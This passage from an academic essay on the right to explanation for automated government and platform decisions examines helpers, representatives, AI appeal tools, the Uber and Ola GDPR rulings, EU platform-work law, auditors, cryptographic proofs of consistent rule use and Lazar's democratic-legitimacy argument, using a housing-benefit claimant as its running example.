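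Independent experts can still leave people dependent on them. Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* examines two common ways of explaining government algorithms: publishing information about the system, and giving counterfactuals, which tell a person what would have had to be different for her to get another result. Pamuk argues that both promise to empower people but create troubling relationships of dependence among the public, officials and AI experts. Vredenburgh could reply that people already depend on officials, and that an adviser they can question is an improvement. This is fair for claimants who can choose their adviser, but those in a town with one overworked advice centre have little protection against bad advice.

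### Decisions without a fixed rule

A more recent objection is that the explanations people need for self-advocacy can make decisions worse. Cordasco and Véliz, writing in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2026, argue that such explanations have to be reliable, so that they track the truth, and verifiable, so that somebody independent can check them. Both requirements conflict with accuracy in what they call open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker cannot set the right criteria in advance and has to discover them. They conclude that the interest in self-advocacy cannot support a general right to explanation. Where an organisation owes substantial reasons, they think the duty rests on legality, fairness or trust.

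Choosing a head chef is probably a decision of this kind. A restaurant owner who tastes the food and watches the candidates at work may recognise the best one without a list of criteria that would have picked her out. If he has to give reasons that an outsider can check, he will be tempted to rely on years of experience and certificates, and may hire a worse cook. Or he can choose by judgement and afterwards write down tidy reasons that won't be the true ones. Cordasco and Véliz say the trade-off arises in human decisions like this and has a counterpart in AI systems.

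An expert helper could ease the conflict, because an explanation for a trained reader need not be simple enough for everyone. A statistician working for Ana can follow a more faithful description of a scoring model than Ana can, and can test it if the council lets her run cases through the model. The council therefore doesn't have to choose a cruder model for claimants to understand. But a helper can't check a rule that doesn't exist. If the owner had no settled criteria for choosing a chef, an expert adviser can't identify them any better than the rejected candidate can.

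Helpers also depend on what the organisation gives them. *The explanation dialogues* (2025) asked experts to assess sample explanations of a bank's automated decisions against European data protection law. The experts judged that the explanations would not let customers understand the decisions, check that they were lawful and fair, or contest them. An adviser could do little to help a customer who had only an explanation like that.

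Another possibility is to keep people in charge of the decision. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) argues against letting AI largely replace human decision-makers and leaving them to check its outputs. It accepts opaque systems in supporting roles as long as somebody can still explain the decision. A helper would then have someone to question, but this would not fully answer Cordasco and Véliz, who think human decision-makers face the same trade-off.

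The objection is weaker in Ana's case than in hiring. The law defines who qualifies for housing benefit and how to count their income, so the council doesn't need to discover the criteria as it goes. Predicting which claims contain errors is more open-ended, and a model may do it better with patterns that nobody can put into words. If the council used the score only to decide which files to read first, it might reasonably keep such a model. Stopping Ana's rent money is different, because the council can check her entitlement against stated rules before it acts. When a high-stakes decision imposes harms or distributes entitlements, Vredenburgh would rule out systems so opaque that people can't learn how to comply. She would accept vaguer explanations for benefits that people merely compete for.

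### From helping Ana to acting for her

A representative, unlike a helper, may read the council's file, settle the claim and tell Ana only that the money is on its way. Whether this is enough depends on which of Vredenburgh's abilities is at stake. A lawyer can contest the duplicate entry for Ana, probably better than she could. A lawyer or union can also put her interests to the council, provided she has said what they are, since people are often the best judges of their own interests. But nobody else can plan her life. If her lawyer never mentions that uneven pay raises the score, she may take the same shifts next winter and lose her benefit again.

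It seems reasonable to count giving reasons to a representative as giving them to Ana only if five conditions hold. First, she must have authorised him to receive them, knowing roughly what she is handing over. Otherwise the council could pick somebody convenient, give him the reasons and declare the matter closed. Second, he must put her interests ahead of the council's and his own, or he may have a motive to keep quiet about what he learns.

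How much a representative needs to know depends on the problem. Almost anyone who can read a payslip could represent Ana over the duplicate entry, but challenging the scoring rule requires some knowledge of statistics. A devoted brother who doesn't understand the file is of little use to her.

The representative must also report back to Ana in terms she can use, at least when she asks. As Dishaw's examples showed, one person can't understand something on another's behalf. Ana is free not to ask, but she must be able to. Special advocates, who see secret evidence in some court cases, don't meet this condition because the rules generally bar them from discussing that evidence with the person concerned.

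Finally, the affected person must be able to dismiss her representative and take her papers to someone else. She can't easily judge his loyalty or competence before he starts work, so she may choose badly. If she couldn't dismiss him, he would decide what happened to her claim.

These conditions don't make the council responsible for the many busy lawyers who are slow to ring their clients. If Ana's lawyer has the reasons and won't pass them on, her complaint is mainly against him, just as a lender whose agent pockets a repayment has to pursue the agent. The council is at fault only if it knew, or should have known, that the reasons would stop with him, for example because it had made him sign a promise not to tell her.

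| Representative | Authorised? | Loyal? | Competent? | Reports back? | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | By her instructions | To her, under professional rules | On law; may need a statistician | Should do so when she asks | Yes, if she can find another |
| Union | For bargaining, by membership; for her own file, only with her agreement | To the members as a group | Often, on workplace systems | Often to members in general | By a vote, or by leaving |
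| Campaign group | Only if she asks it to act | To its cause | Often on systems, less often on single cases | Often to the public | She can withdraw any authority she gave |
| Guardian | By law or a court order | Should be to her | Varies | As far as she can understand | Usually by a court |

The union is the hardest of these to classify. Suppose the software that allocates shifts at Ana's catering firm has cut her hours. The firm offers to change a rule that hurts two hundred members if the union stops asking about Ana. The union might have good reason to accept, since it has to think of all its members, but Ana hasn't agreed to give up her explanation for their sake. So a union can properly receive a defence of the whole system on its members' behalf, but it needs Ana's agreement before it takes over or trades away the explanation of what happened to her.

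A campaign group may know more about the scoring system than anybody else outside the government, and what it publishes could help Ana a lot. But the group isn't her representative if she has never heard of it, and the council can still owe her a reply after fully answering the group's questions.

Guardians fail the tests of personal choice because somebody who can't appoint a guardian usually can't dismiss one either. Other people therefore have to monitor the guardian on her behalf. American medical privacy rules let doctors do some of this, and courts can do more. It also matters that the guardian tells her whatever she can understand.

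### The Uber and Ola drivers

Three rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal on 4 April 2023 show how a union can back a claim without taking it over. A group of London drivers sued the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola with the help of the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the drivers wanted to know how the companies' algorithms matched drivers with passengers, calculated fares and estimated the likelihood of fraud. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain data about themselves, supported the union.

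The drivers made the requests in their own right under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 15 gives people access to the personal data an organisation holds about them and, for certain automated decisions, to meaningful information about the logic involved.

One of the cases concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber said software had flagged the drivers and two members of its risk team had then decided to close the accounts. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that the court found too little evidence of real human involvement for three of the drivers. Uber had not shown how its staff influenced the outcome, and the court saw no sign that anyone had asked these drivers for their side. The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed that driver in person before closing the account,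 which made human involvement plausible.

The court required Uber and Ola to give information about the factors behind a decision and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", in enough detail for the driver to understand the reasons, and did not let them withhold everything as a trade secret. WageIndicator's *April 2023* records that the Ola case covered drivers' fraud scores and "earning profiles" as well as the allocation of journeys. In the Uber data case, the court gave the company a month to provide access to personal data or face a penalty, and held that PDF files were not a structured, machine-readable form. The ruling on format helps an organisation that collects drivers' data more than it helps most drivers, who are unlikely to load their trip records into a database.

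The companies had to give the information to the drivers, even though a union supported them, and Uber had to pay the drivers when it failed to comply. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that in October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had sent two drivers, from Britain and Portugal, only further details of the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed as symbolic, and nothing useful about the automated part of the decision. The penalty of €4,000 a day, payable to the drivers, had reached €584,000. One would expect this if the companies owed the explanation to the drivers personally.

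The union wanted the data partly for its wider campaign over drivers' rights. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported that, at an earlier stage of the litigation, the District Court held that this separate interest did not make the drivers' requests an abuse. The ruling seems right, since a representative can have its own cause and still meet the loyalty condition, as long as the cause doesn't come at the client's expense. The union's and a driver's interests could still conflict if, say, Uber offered the driver a generous settlement on condition of silence and the union wanted a public judgment.

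Worker Info Exchange dealt with the problem sensibly. It offered to help workers request their data, which the companies would send directly to them. Each worker could then see what was in the file before deciding whether to add it to a shared data trust. The group could still pool the records of everyone who agreed and look for patterns.

The ruling against the fourth driver is harder to defend. Someone who loses their livelihood needs reasons just as much whether or not an employee took part in the decision. Metikoš criticises the court for reading Article 15 as covering only fully automated decisions, when an algorithm may play a crucial part in decisions that people formally make. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which granted a request in 2020 although the decision was not fully automated.

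### Associations and workers' representatives in European law

Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person appoint a non-profit body to complain to a data protection authority or go to court on her behalf. The body must have public-interest aims and be active in protecting people's data rights, which fits Worker Info Exchange more easily than an ordinary trade union. It can also claim compensation for her if national law allows.

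Article 80 covers rights to enforce the law. It doesn't mention the right of access in Article 15, so a body requesting someone's file on her behalf has to rely on the ordinary rules about acting with another person's authority. This division suits a personal right quite well, because the body can challenge a refusal to explain, but if it wins, the organisation has to inform the person.

The article's second paragraph also allows EU countries to let such bodies complain or sue without a mandate if they believe an organisation has infringed people's rights. In July 2024 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed, in a case between a German consumer federation and Meta, that such actions can cover a failure to give users the information the GDPR requires. A body acting this way fails the first of the five conditions and is closer to an overseer. This is hardly objectionable if the body wins users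 information they would otherwise never have received. It would be worse if the body could settle the case on terms that left users without an explanation, because none of them had given it that power.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives workers and their representatives separate rights to information about automated systems. It covers people who find work through apps, about 43 million in the EU according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Under Article 9, platforms must give each worker concise information about the systems that directly affect her, including the main factors and their relative importance, and more detail if she asks. Workers' representatives get the detailed information for all the relevant systems before the platform introduces or changes them.

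Under Article 11, the worker can demand an explanation of a particular decision and speak to a contact person trained and authorized to discuss it. If the platform suspends her account or refuses to pay her, it must give her written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can also ask it to review the decision, as can representatives acting for her where national law or practice allows. The right covers decisions that an automated system takes or merely supports, so it would apply to the driver whose claim the Amsterdam court rejected.

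The Directive includes a version of Vredenburgh's free expert. When a platform consults its employees' representatives about these systems, they can bring in an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay, as long as the cost is proportionate. Because the representatives choose the expert, they avoid the problem with advisers whom the decision-maker appoints. But the expert is there to help the representatives assess the system, and a courier who wants to know why the app suspended her can't use the same service.

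Most of these workers do not yet have these rights in national law. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the Directive into their legislation, and all but four missed the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli had listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having met it, and Haász (2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*) lists those three and Lithuania. About half of the other countries were debating bills, while France was still drafting one. In Germany, the upper house of parliament had recently had to ask the government for a draft (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). The Czech draft would bring its main provisions into force on 1 January 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform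 Work Directive*).

A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until her country has passed a law to implement it. A courier in Berlin therefore still depends mainly on the GDPR, as the London drivers did. Even with help from a union and a lawyer, two of those drivers were still waiting for a proper answer six months after winning.

### Software that drafts appeals

People who have no union or lawyer increasingly turn to AI. In the United States, services such as Claimable and Counterforce Health draft letters for patients whose insurers have refused to pay for treatment. Many others use a general chatbot. Stanford HAI reports that the law professor Daniel Ho found signs of AI use in more than a third of the civil lawsuits, excluding debt collection, that people filed in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties in 2026. These signs do not prove that AI was used.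 Ho and his colleagues had to calibrate their detection software on court filings already known to contain AI errors, and they acknowledge that it is hard to show that AI caused a rise in cases.

These figures also don't measure whether AI helped the people who used it. Success rates for appeal letters would be hard to interpret too, because patients who appeal may have stronger cases than those who give up. A fair test would compare similar patients with and without the software, and also measure whether they understood afterwards why the insurer had refused.

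When Ana pastes the council's letter into a chatbot, asks what it means and sends off a draft she has read and corrected, the software is a helper, because she has the reasons and decides what to say. Vredenburgh would allow AI systems to serve as free experts in some cases, answering people's questions about how a decision works. But she has in mind competitive benefits, where no single decision matters too much, and would save human experts for people going through an appeal. She thinks the case for a human adviser is stronger for a claimant about to lose her home.

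A tool becomes more like a representative if it opens the council's messages, chooses the grounds of appeal and files the papers while Ana is at work. She can authorise the tool and switch it off, so it may be easier to remove than a lawyer. She can be less sure that it will act in her interests, because software has no professional duties of its own and she has to rely on the company that runs it, which may also sell services to councils or insurers. If the company's terms of service disclaim all responsibility for the result, it is hard to say that anyone has agreed to act for her.

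A program may also do the job badly. It might cite a court case that doesn't exist, or confidently allege discrimination without asking for a payslip. Ana could spot the second mistake if she read the draft, which is a good reason for such tools to show people drafts before sending them.

The software could report back to Ana better than many lawyers would, since she can ask it at midnight why her benefit stopped and then ask for a simpler explanation. But if the council has told her only that her benefit has ended, the software can only guess at the reasons, and she may mistake a plausible guess for the council's explanation. She still needs the council's actual reasons, including when she asks a program to argue for her.

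## The view that auditors, courts and regulators can stand in for the person

Even with help from a lawyer, a union or a chatbot, a claimant still has to bring her own case, and many people whose benefits stop never do. Some writers would rather have the council explain its decisions to people whose job is to check them. They argue that explanations matter because they prevent wrong and unfair decisions, so the council should give them to whoever can best use them for that purpose. That will often be an auditor, a court or a regulator rather than Ana.

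On this view, the council owes Ana a correct and fair decision, and explaining the decision is one way to make sure she gets it. She has no claim to read the explanation herself, just as a hotel guest has no claim to read the boiler's service record. She also couldn't cancel an audit by saying she isn't interested, because the audit protects other claimants too.

### Why an overseer might make better use of an explanation

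Ana can check her own income, but discrimination shows up only when somebody compares many people's results, as in Vredenburgh's example of hiring rates. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out that a system that relies on people to check their own cases will also miss favours. If an official quietly exempts a cousin from the scoring, the cousin is unlikely to complain. An auditor with access to all the files could find both problems.

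Checking an automated decision takes time as well as skill. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) warn that individual privacy rights have put an unreasonable burden on ordinary people. They fear that a right to information about algorithms would add a "transparency fallacy", in which people seem to have a remedy but it doesn't really help them. They would keep individual rights but give more attention to impact assessments, judicial review and agencies that act on users' behalf.

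A duty to give reasons can also improve a decision before anyone reads the reasons. A clerk explaining a decision to Ana in writing may notice that her income looks odd. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) argues that explanations for the people affected largely lose this benefit when a machine makes the prediction. People still design the system, though, and having to defend it to an expert might make them more careful. But the paper lists three other purposes of giving reasons in law: supporting due process, affirming the human agency of both sides and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. An auditor's report does little for Ana's agency, so this argument for explaining decisions to experts will mainly persuade people who care most about getting decisions right.

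Bringing in an overseer also changes who has to prove what. Huang and Grote (2026) note in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that a person who contests a decision has to find the error herself, whereas developers and decision-makers have to show that their system is reliable. They describe a division of labour in which experts validate, audit and monitor the system to produce evidence of its reliability, and everybody else is entitled to an assurance that this evidence exists and is good enough. Under this arrangement, Ana would at least hear that somebody competent had checked the scoring.

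In the United States, lenders must give reasons for refusing credit, so a rejected borrower should learn what counted against her. New York City's Local Law 144 instead requires a bias audit when employers use automated tools to hire people, and requires employers to give notice, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A rejected job applicant may therefore learn only that the employer used a tool and that it was audited.

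### Three versions of the right, and the case against them

Karlan and Kugelberg argue against three versions of the right to an explanation. The first would let Ana demand an explanation of the specific decision to stop her benefit. The second rests on public reason, the idea that people who hold power must be able to justify its use on grounds that citizens with different values could all accept. The third is a right to a higher-level explanation of the whole automated decision-making system, which is close to a system-level justification.

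Ana's case illustrates how such a right could be, as they argue, superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best means to its ends. An explanation of the decision about her would be superfluous if a tribunal worked out her income from scratch whenever she appealed, since it would find the duplicate entry anyway. It would be impossible if the scoring model combined hundreds of facts in a way that nobody could put into words. Citizens who want to know whether the council is using its power properly might learn more from a count of the irregular earners who wrongly lost money than from an explanation of the model.

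The claim that explanations are superfluous is the easiest of these to doubt. A tribunal hears only from people who appeal, and Ana may not appeal if she assumes the council had a good reason for its decision.

Karlan and Kugelberg also argue that defenders of the right are inconsistent. They point out that governments rely on complicated science in many areas of policy, and they see no justification for demanding more from certain automated decisions. A fisheries ministry may use a model of fish stocks to cut a boat owner's quota, for example, and few people think it owes him an explanation of the model. Defenders can reply that the council's decision, unlike the quota, depends on supposed facts about Ana, and she is the best witness to them. That seems right, but it is more a reason to show her those facts than to explain how the council weighed them.

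### The exception for individual mistakes

Karlan and Kugelberg accept that sometimes only an explanation can secure an important good, such as catching an unjustified decision about one person. But they consider these cases "too rare and scattered" to support something as weighty as a right. Ana's duplicate entry could easily be one of these cases.

A rare mistake can still affect many people. If one in every thousand housing benefit claims contained a mistake that only an explanation would catch, about 2,000 households among Britain's two million claimants would be affected. Councils can't reserve explanations for these households because they don't know which ones they are. Shops give every customer an itemised receipt for the same reason, although most bills are right.

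But a receipt costs almost nothing, and a right to an explanation might force the council to give up a more accurate system. Karlan and Kugelberg could also accept a right to check one's data and still deny a right to an explanation. To find the duplicate entry, Ana needs only a list of the income figures in her file, or a letter asking "Did you earn £2,400 in March?" before the payments stop. She could answer that without knowing anything about risk scores. Accepting this right would still be a real concession, because from a letter that picks out the suspicious month she would learn a good part of why the council is worried.

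A bigger difficulty is that the exception covers any important good that only an explanation can secure. If it is important for Ana to understand what happened to her, or to receive a proper apology, no auditor can secure that for her. The same would be true of nearly everyone who suffers from a wrong decision, so these cases wouldn't be rare. Karlan and Kugelberg therefore need to show that such goods matter less than their opponents suppose, or that people can get them in some other way.

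### Judging a system by its results

The philosopher Elanor Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, suggests examining what automated decisions do instead of asking for the reasons behind them. She first asks what a useful explanation would have to contain and, like Vredenburgh, thinks people often need to know why a fact counted against them, not just that it did. For example, a bank that refuses someone a mortgage for lack of a long borrowing history might value one because it shows responsible use of credit, or only because it tends to go with being well off.

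Taylor doubts that anyone can reliably find out even which facts made the difference to a complex system's decision. She thinks it may make no more sense to ask a machine for its reasons than to ask a cloud why it rained. The organisation that uses the machine may have reasons, but it often keeps them secret. A right to explanations this rich would also subject banks, schools and hospitals to far more scrutiny than human bank managers ever faced.

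Taylor concludes that bad results are enough reason to act. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object without first discovering why. She compares this with Kate Manne's account of misogyny, which focuses on what women face rather than what misogynists think.

The British school grades of 2020 show what this approach can achieve. During the pandemic, automated calculations replaced many students' exams. They took a school's expected performance into account, so students from underperforming schools got lower grades. People could object to that pattern without reading any code. But every student could compare her grade with the one she had expected, whereas nobody can see at a glance which benefit claimants should have kept their benefit.

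A regulator, an auditor or a team of researchers could do this kind of checking. For the council's system, they would have to see who lost benefit and work out independently which of those people were entitled to it. They would also need the results broken down by working pattern. If the council doesn't record who works irregular shifts, the harm to people like Ana may not show in the overall results.

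Taylor leaves open how well a focus on results can serve each purpose of explanation, including individual autonomy. Ana might learn from a table of results that the system treats caterers badly, but not how to keep her benefit next winter. Taylor's argument is also weaker for secretive organisations than for machines, because Parliament can make a council give reasons. The council's refusal so far to publish its reasons shouldn't exempt it from questions about them.

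### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors have long prescribed aspirin and lithium without knowing exactly how they work. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London compared medical AI to these drugs to question demands that it be explainable. As Taylor reports his argument, many clinical recommendations have strong evidence behind them but are not well explained, so it is misguided to demand an explanation of every automated recommendation.

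In London's comparison, the researchers who run clinical trials and the regulators who approve drugs do the checking. They need to see how patients who took the drug fared against similar patients who didn't, including any side effects, but they don't need to know how the drug works.

The comparison is a good argument against banning every system that nobody fully understands. It is less helpful for deciding who should receive an explanation that somebody already has. No one is keeping the mechanism of lithium from patients, whereas the council has the duplicate entry in its own records. Doctors may also reasonably prescribe a drug that helps most patients and does nothing for the rest. But if Ana is entitled to housing benefit, the council can't excuse stopping it by pointing out that it was right about most other claimants.

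In *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Da Silva builds a political argument on the same comparison. He argues mainly against Jocelyn Maclure, who wants the law to require organisations to show that they can explain and justify algorithmic decisions affecting people's wellbeing, rights and opportunities. Maclure accepts that human thinking is opaque too, but says institutions make up for this with court proceedings and administrative review. Da Silva replies that institutions can do the same for AI.

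He describes several bodies that could do so. Research ethics boards oversee the trials of a new tool, and a national regulator reviews its safety and effectiveness before anyone can sell it as a medical device. In Canada, provinces may then consult further studies of its quality and cost before they pay for it. Hospital rules, professional guidelines and negligence law limit how doctors use it. These bodies would have to see how the tool performs on varied groups of patients, why its developers made their technical choices, and what independent auditors find after it goes on sale.

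On this view, auditors, courts and regulators would not need a full account of how a tool reaches its answers. Da Silva imagines a tool that keeps outperforming doctors on new and varied data, even though SHAP, a method for estimating how much each input contributed to a result, produces a strange explanation of its recommendations. He would investigate the oddity but leave the tool on the market.

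Da Silva defends at least the lower-risk tools, but he thinks doctors should tell patients about risks and alternatives and, normally, that nobody can explain the AI. For decisions about rationing care, he relies on a standard from Norman Daniels and James Sabin that includes opportunities for review and appeal. A council that stops rent money without warning or reason would probably fail that standard, since it is hard to appeal sensibly against a decision without knowing its basis.

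### Disclosure to trusted examiners

Sometimes an organisation could explain its system but has a motive not to publish the explanation. A council may fear that dishonest claimants would learn how to keep their scores down, and a bank may want to protect its formula. The law professor Frank Pasquale calls one compromise "qualified transparency": the organisation discloses its system to trusted examiners, who keep what they learn confidential. His 2010 article on the subject dealt with internet intermediaries, and Kroll and colleagues cite it for the suggestion that transparency could hold broadband carriers to account for favouritism and discrimination.

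How much this achieves depends on what the examiner can see. If a system learned its rule from data, the source code shows how it learned but not the rule itself. Kroll and colleagues add that testing a system only from the outside, by varying the inputs and watching the outputs, is the least powerful method. A thorough examiner of the council's scoring would want the finished model, the data behind it and the ability to run cases through it, and would have to return whenever the council changed anything. To find Ana's duplicate entry, the examiner would also need her file and something to compare it with, such as her employer's payroll records.

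Even a thorough examiner may have seen a different system from the one that scored Ana, so an inspection in March doesn't prove which rule the council applied in May. Volkswagen designed its engine software to defeat emissions tests, and some American polling places have used updated voting software in place of the certified version.

### Proving that the council applied a secret rule

Kroll and colleagues address this problem with two tools from cryptography. A cryptographic commitment works like a sealed envelope. The council takes a digital file, such as the software that contains its scoring rule, and uses it to compute a short string of characters and a secret opening key. It then publishes the string. Nobody can work out the rule from the string alone, and the council can't swap in a different rule later, because it is practically impossible to find another file and key that match the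 string.

A zero-knowledge proof lets somebody prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A standard classroom example uses a red ball and a green ball that look the same to a colour-blind friend. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You then tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you could only guess, and your chance of being right twenty times in a row would be about one in a million. After twenty correct answers he can be almost certain that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

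The council could combine the two tools as follows. Call its rule *f*, Ana's data *x* and the result *y*.

1. Before it considers any claims, the council publishes a commitment to *f* somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
2. When it decides Ana's claim, it publishes commitments to *x* and *y*, which reveal neither her income nor the result.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that *f*(*x*) = *y*. In other words, the sealed rule, applied to the sealed data, produces the sealed result. Ana or a journalist can check the proof with a computer and learn nothing more about the rule.
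4. Anyone can compare the commitments across claims to see whether the council used the same rule each time.
5. If Ana challenges the decision, a court can order the council to hand over the rule, the data and the keys, and can check that they match what it published.

Commitments alone would not be enough. The council could seal a meaningless file, or destroy the key and blame an accident. A court might then assume the worst, but it wouldn't know what had happened. The proof in step 3 deals with this in advance, because the council can't produce a valid one unless the sealed rule, data and result are consistent.

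| Claim | Does the method establish it? |
|---|---|
| The council fixed its rule before Ana applied | Yes, if it published the commitment before then |
| It used the same rule for Ana as for other claimants | Yes, if the commitments to the rule match |
| The rule, applied to the data on file, gives the recorded result | Yes |
| The data on file are true | No; the proof would be equally valid with one month's pay entered twice |
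| The rule is fair, lawful or sensible | No; the council could penalise irregular earners with perfect consistency |

Kroll and colleagues say the method guarantees "procedural regularity" but doesn't make a rule good policy. They can extend it to prove some specific properties of a rule, for instance that a credit score would have been the same if the applicant's gender were reversed. Similarly, somebody might ask the council to prove that Ana would have kept her benefit if she had earned the same yearly total in equal monthly amounts. The council couldn't, because its rule treats uneven pay as a warning sign. But somebody has to think of asking for that proof, and people with uneven pay are more likely to do so than an auditor on a steady salary.

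"Accountable Algorithms" uses the example of the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers permanent residence to 50,000 people a year. Some applicants suspect the government of choosing favourites, and programming errors and lax management caused the 2012 lottery to report the wrong results at first. If the State Department published cryptographic commitments to its software and the applications, and used a random number that no one could rig, it could prove that it had drawn the winners properly without revealing who applied. It would be harder to prove that nobody had added invented applicants to the draw.

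The method suits a lottery unusually well because no applicant deserves to win more than another, so fairness mostly requires using the same rule for everyone. Housing benefit, by contrast, depends on facts about the claimant, and a decision can follow the same rule as every other and still get those facts wrong. Kroll and colleagues say each visa applicant could be sure that the decision was "fully explainable". A court could get the explanation, but the applicant would know only that it existed.

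*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* applies similar tools to government access to encrypted data under rules that may be secret. It proposes records that the public could audit without seeing their contents or the rules. A citizen could then verify that officials were following the rules without knowing whether the rules were just.

### Trusting the people who check

All these arrangements require Ana to trust somebody she didn't choose. Cryptography lets her verify some things for herself, but she still has to rely on other people to judge whether the rule is fair. Pamuk's worry about depending on experts applies here too, and Ana can't dismiss an auditor the way she could dismiss a lawyer. Kim and Routledge treat trust itself as a reason to explain decisions afterwards, so an organisation could hardly use people's trust as an excuse for not explaining them.

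Huang and Grote object that the alternatives to a right to explanation leave out the individual's agency. They apply this objection to Karlan and Kugelberg's denial of the right, to Taylor's turn towards effects on society, and to Grote's own proposal with Norbert Paulo that independent institutions should establish that models are safe, as they do in medicine.

Defenders of overseers can reply that people rightly rely on inspectors all the time. Diners can't test a kitchen for salmonella and passengers can't work out why an aircraft crashed, so they leave this to people with the training, the equipment and the legal power to demand access. The comparison works well for the scoring rule, which affects thousands of people in the same way and takes expertise to judge, and a good inspector could protect even claimants who don't know about the inspection.

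It works less well for Ana's duplicate entry. A food inspector checks conditions that all customers share and leaves them to notice and complain if their own chicken is raw. Ana can't do the same, because she can't see her file. Inspection failures in restaurants and aviation also tend to come to light, because customers fall ill or another aircraft crashes. A benefit that the council wrongly stopped looks the same from the outside as one that it rightly stopped. If claimants don't know enough to complain, an overseer could miss many such mistakes without anyone noticing.

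Restaurant customers who distrust the inspectors can eat at home, but Ana has only one council to claim from. The council has also treated her claim as suspect, whereas a kitchen inspection involves no judgement about the diners. She may reasonably want to answer that suspicion herself.

The inspectors in these examples also make their findings public. Customers can look up a restaurant's hygiene rating, and air accident investigators publish detailed reports on why an aircraft crashed. The investigators' job is to prevent further accidents rather than to decide who should pay for the last one, so survivors and bereaved families can read the report and then bring their own claims. An auditor who followed their example would tell Ana about the duplicate entry.

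## The view that explanations are owed to the public

Some philosophers think a council owes an account of its benefit decisions to everyone it governs, including people who will never claim, much as air accident investigators publish reports that anyone who flies can read. On this view, a claimant can't waive the duty on everyone's behalf, and a letter to her alone wouldn't fulfil it.

Seth Lazar makes the main argument for this view in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, published in its final form in 2024.

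### From power to publicity

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes when those people can't do the same in return. He thinks people who hold such power must always justify it, even if they use it well, because it threatens freedom from wrongful interference, equality between citizens and a community's control over its own affairs. They have to show that they use it for good ends, that they use it in the right way (procedural legitimacy), and that they are the right people to have it (proper authority).

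A council could meet the first standard and fail the other two. Suppose its scoring system stopped only claims that were wrong, but a contractor had quietly chosen the threshold and nobody could appeal. Good results would not give the council legitimacy or authority. To be legitimate, it must keep within its remit, apply known rules consistently, let people see and answer the case against them, and face consequences if it breaks the rules. To have authority, it must be able to trace the choice of threshold back through officials and elected bodies to the voters.

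Lazar argues that both standards depend on publicity, meaning that the people who authorise power must be able to find out whether officials are using it legitimately and with authority. This is partly because voters can't punish a breach they can't detect. But he also thinks secrecy damages legitimacy and authority directly, because citizens who can't tell whether officials treat them as equals don't have equal standing, however well the officials behave.

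Lazar illustrates the point about authority with a town that appoints 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only them and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. She may be a real constable, but if she can't show it, it is hard to see how her order gives you a reason to obey. He concludes that the town tried to give its constables authority and failed.

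A badge would solve the constable's problem without explaining why she picked on you. Lazar therefore needs the further claim that citizens can't judge whether a decision was legitimate unless they know how officials reached it and who was responsible. He adds that when officials act in the public's name, the public should have some access to their reasons. He thinks a community that relies on a model nobody can understand is like somebody who runs her life by horoscopes. She may be lucky and do well, but she governs herself less than somebody who makes the same choices and understands why they are right.

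This is also Lazar's answer to Alex John London's comparison with medicines. People would have good reason to overthrow a wise and kind dictator, so good results can't be all that matters. Medicine is also a special case, because researchers can test a treatment in trials, and patients can usually trust doctors, who want them to recover. In some of Lazar's other examples, testing is impossible, since nobody can discover whether a jailed defendant would have been rearrested if released. The point about testing is weaker for housing benefit, because anyone with Ana's payslips can work out whether she was entitled to her money.

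### What citizens could ask for

If the purpose of explanations is to make power legitimate, the council owes them to everyone to whom it owes legitimacy. Lazar thinks this includes people whose freedom a system restricts, such as Ana, "but also (and primarily)" the wider political community. To support this priority, he imagines officials who make a justified decision in an improper way. He thinks the person affected will often have no valid complaint, although she might if they denied her due process, but that everyone else clearly has one, because they share a right to decide who exercises power and how. This is less obvious than he suggests. If a clerk refused Ana's claim on a whim and the refusal happened to be correct, most people would think she had more to complain about than her neighbours did.

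A duty to the public requires the council to be able to explain its decisions, or supply the material for an explanation, if somebody asks. It doesn't require a letter to every claimant. This does little for a claimant who doesn't know there is anything to ask about, so the council would at least have to announce that it scores claims.

It may also be enough to explain the system instead of each decision. Lazar says the choice depends on how much is at stake for individuals and how feasible individual explanations are. When each decision matters little but the total effect is large, as when a social media company decides which posts to promote, an account of the whole system is more urgent. Losing rent money is more serious than having a post demoted, so by Lazar's test Ana has a fairly good case for an explanation of the decision about her too.

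The explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether officials are using their power properly. Lazar doesn't expect the council to tailor it to each person or to describe every calculation. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data it uses, whether it treats similar people alike and who made the important choices. They should also learn whether a small change in the data would have reversed a decision. In the case of Ana's council, they would learn that one duplicated payslip is enough to end a claim, but not whose claim it ended.

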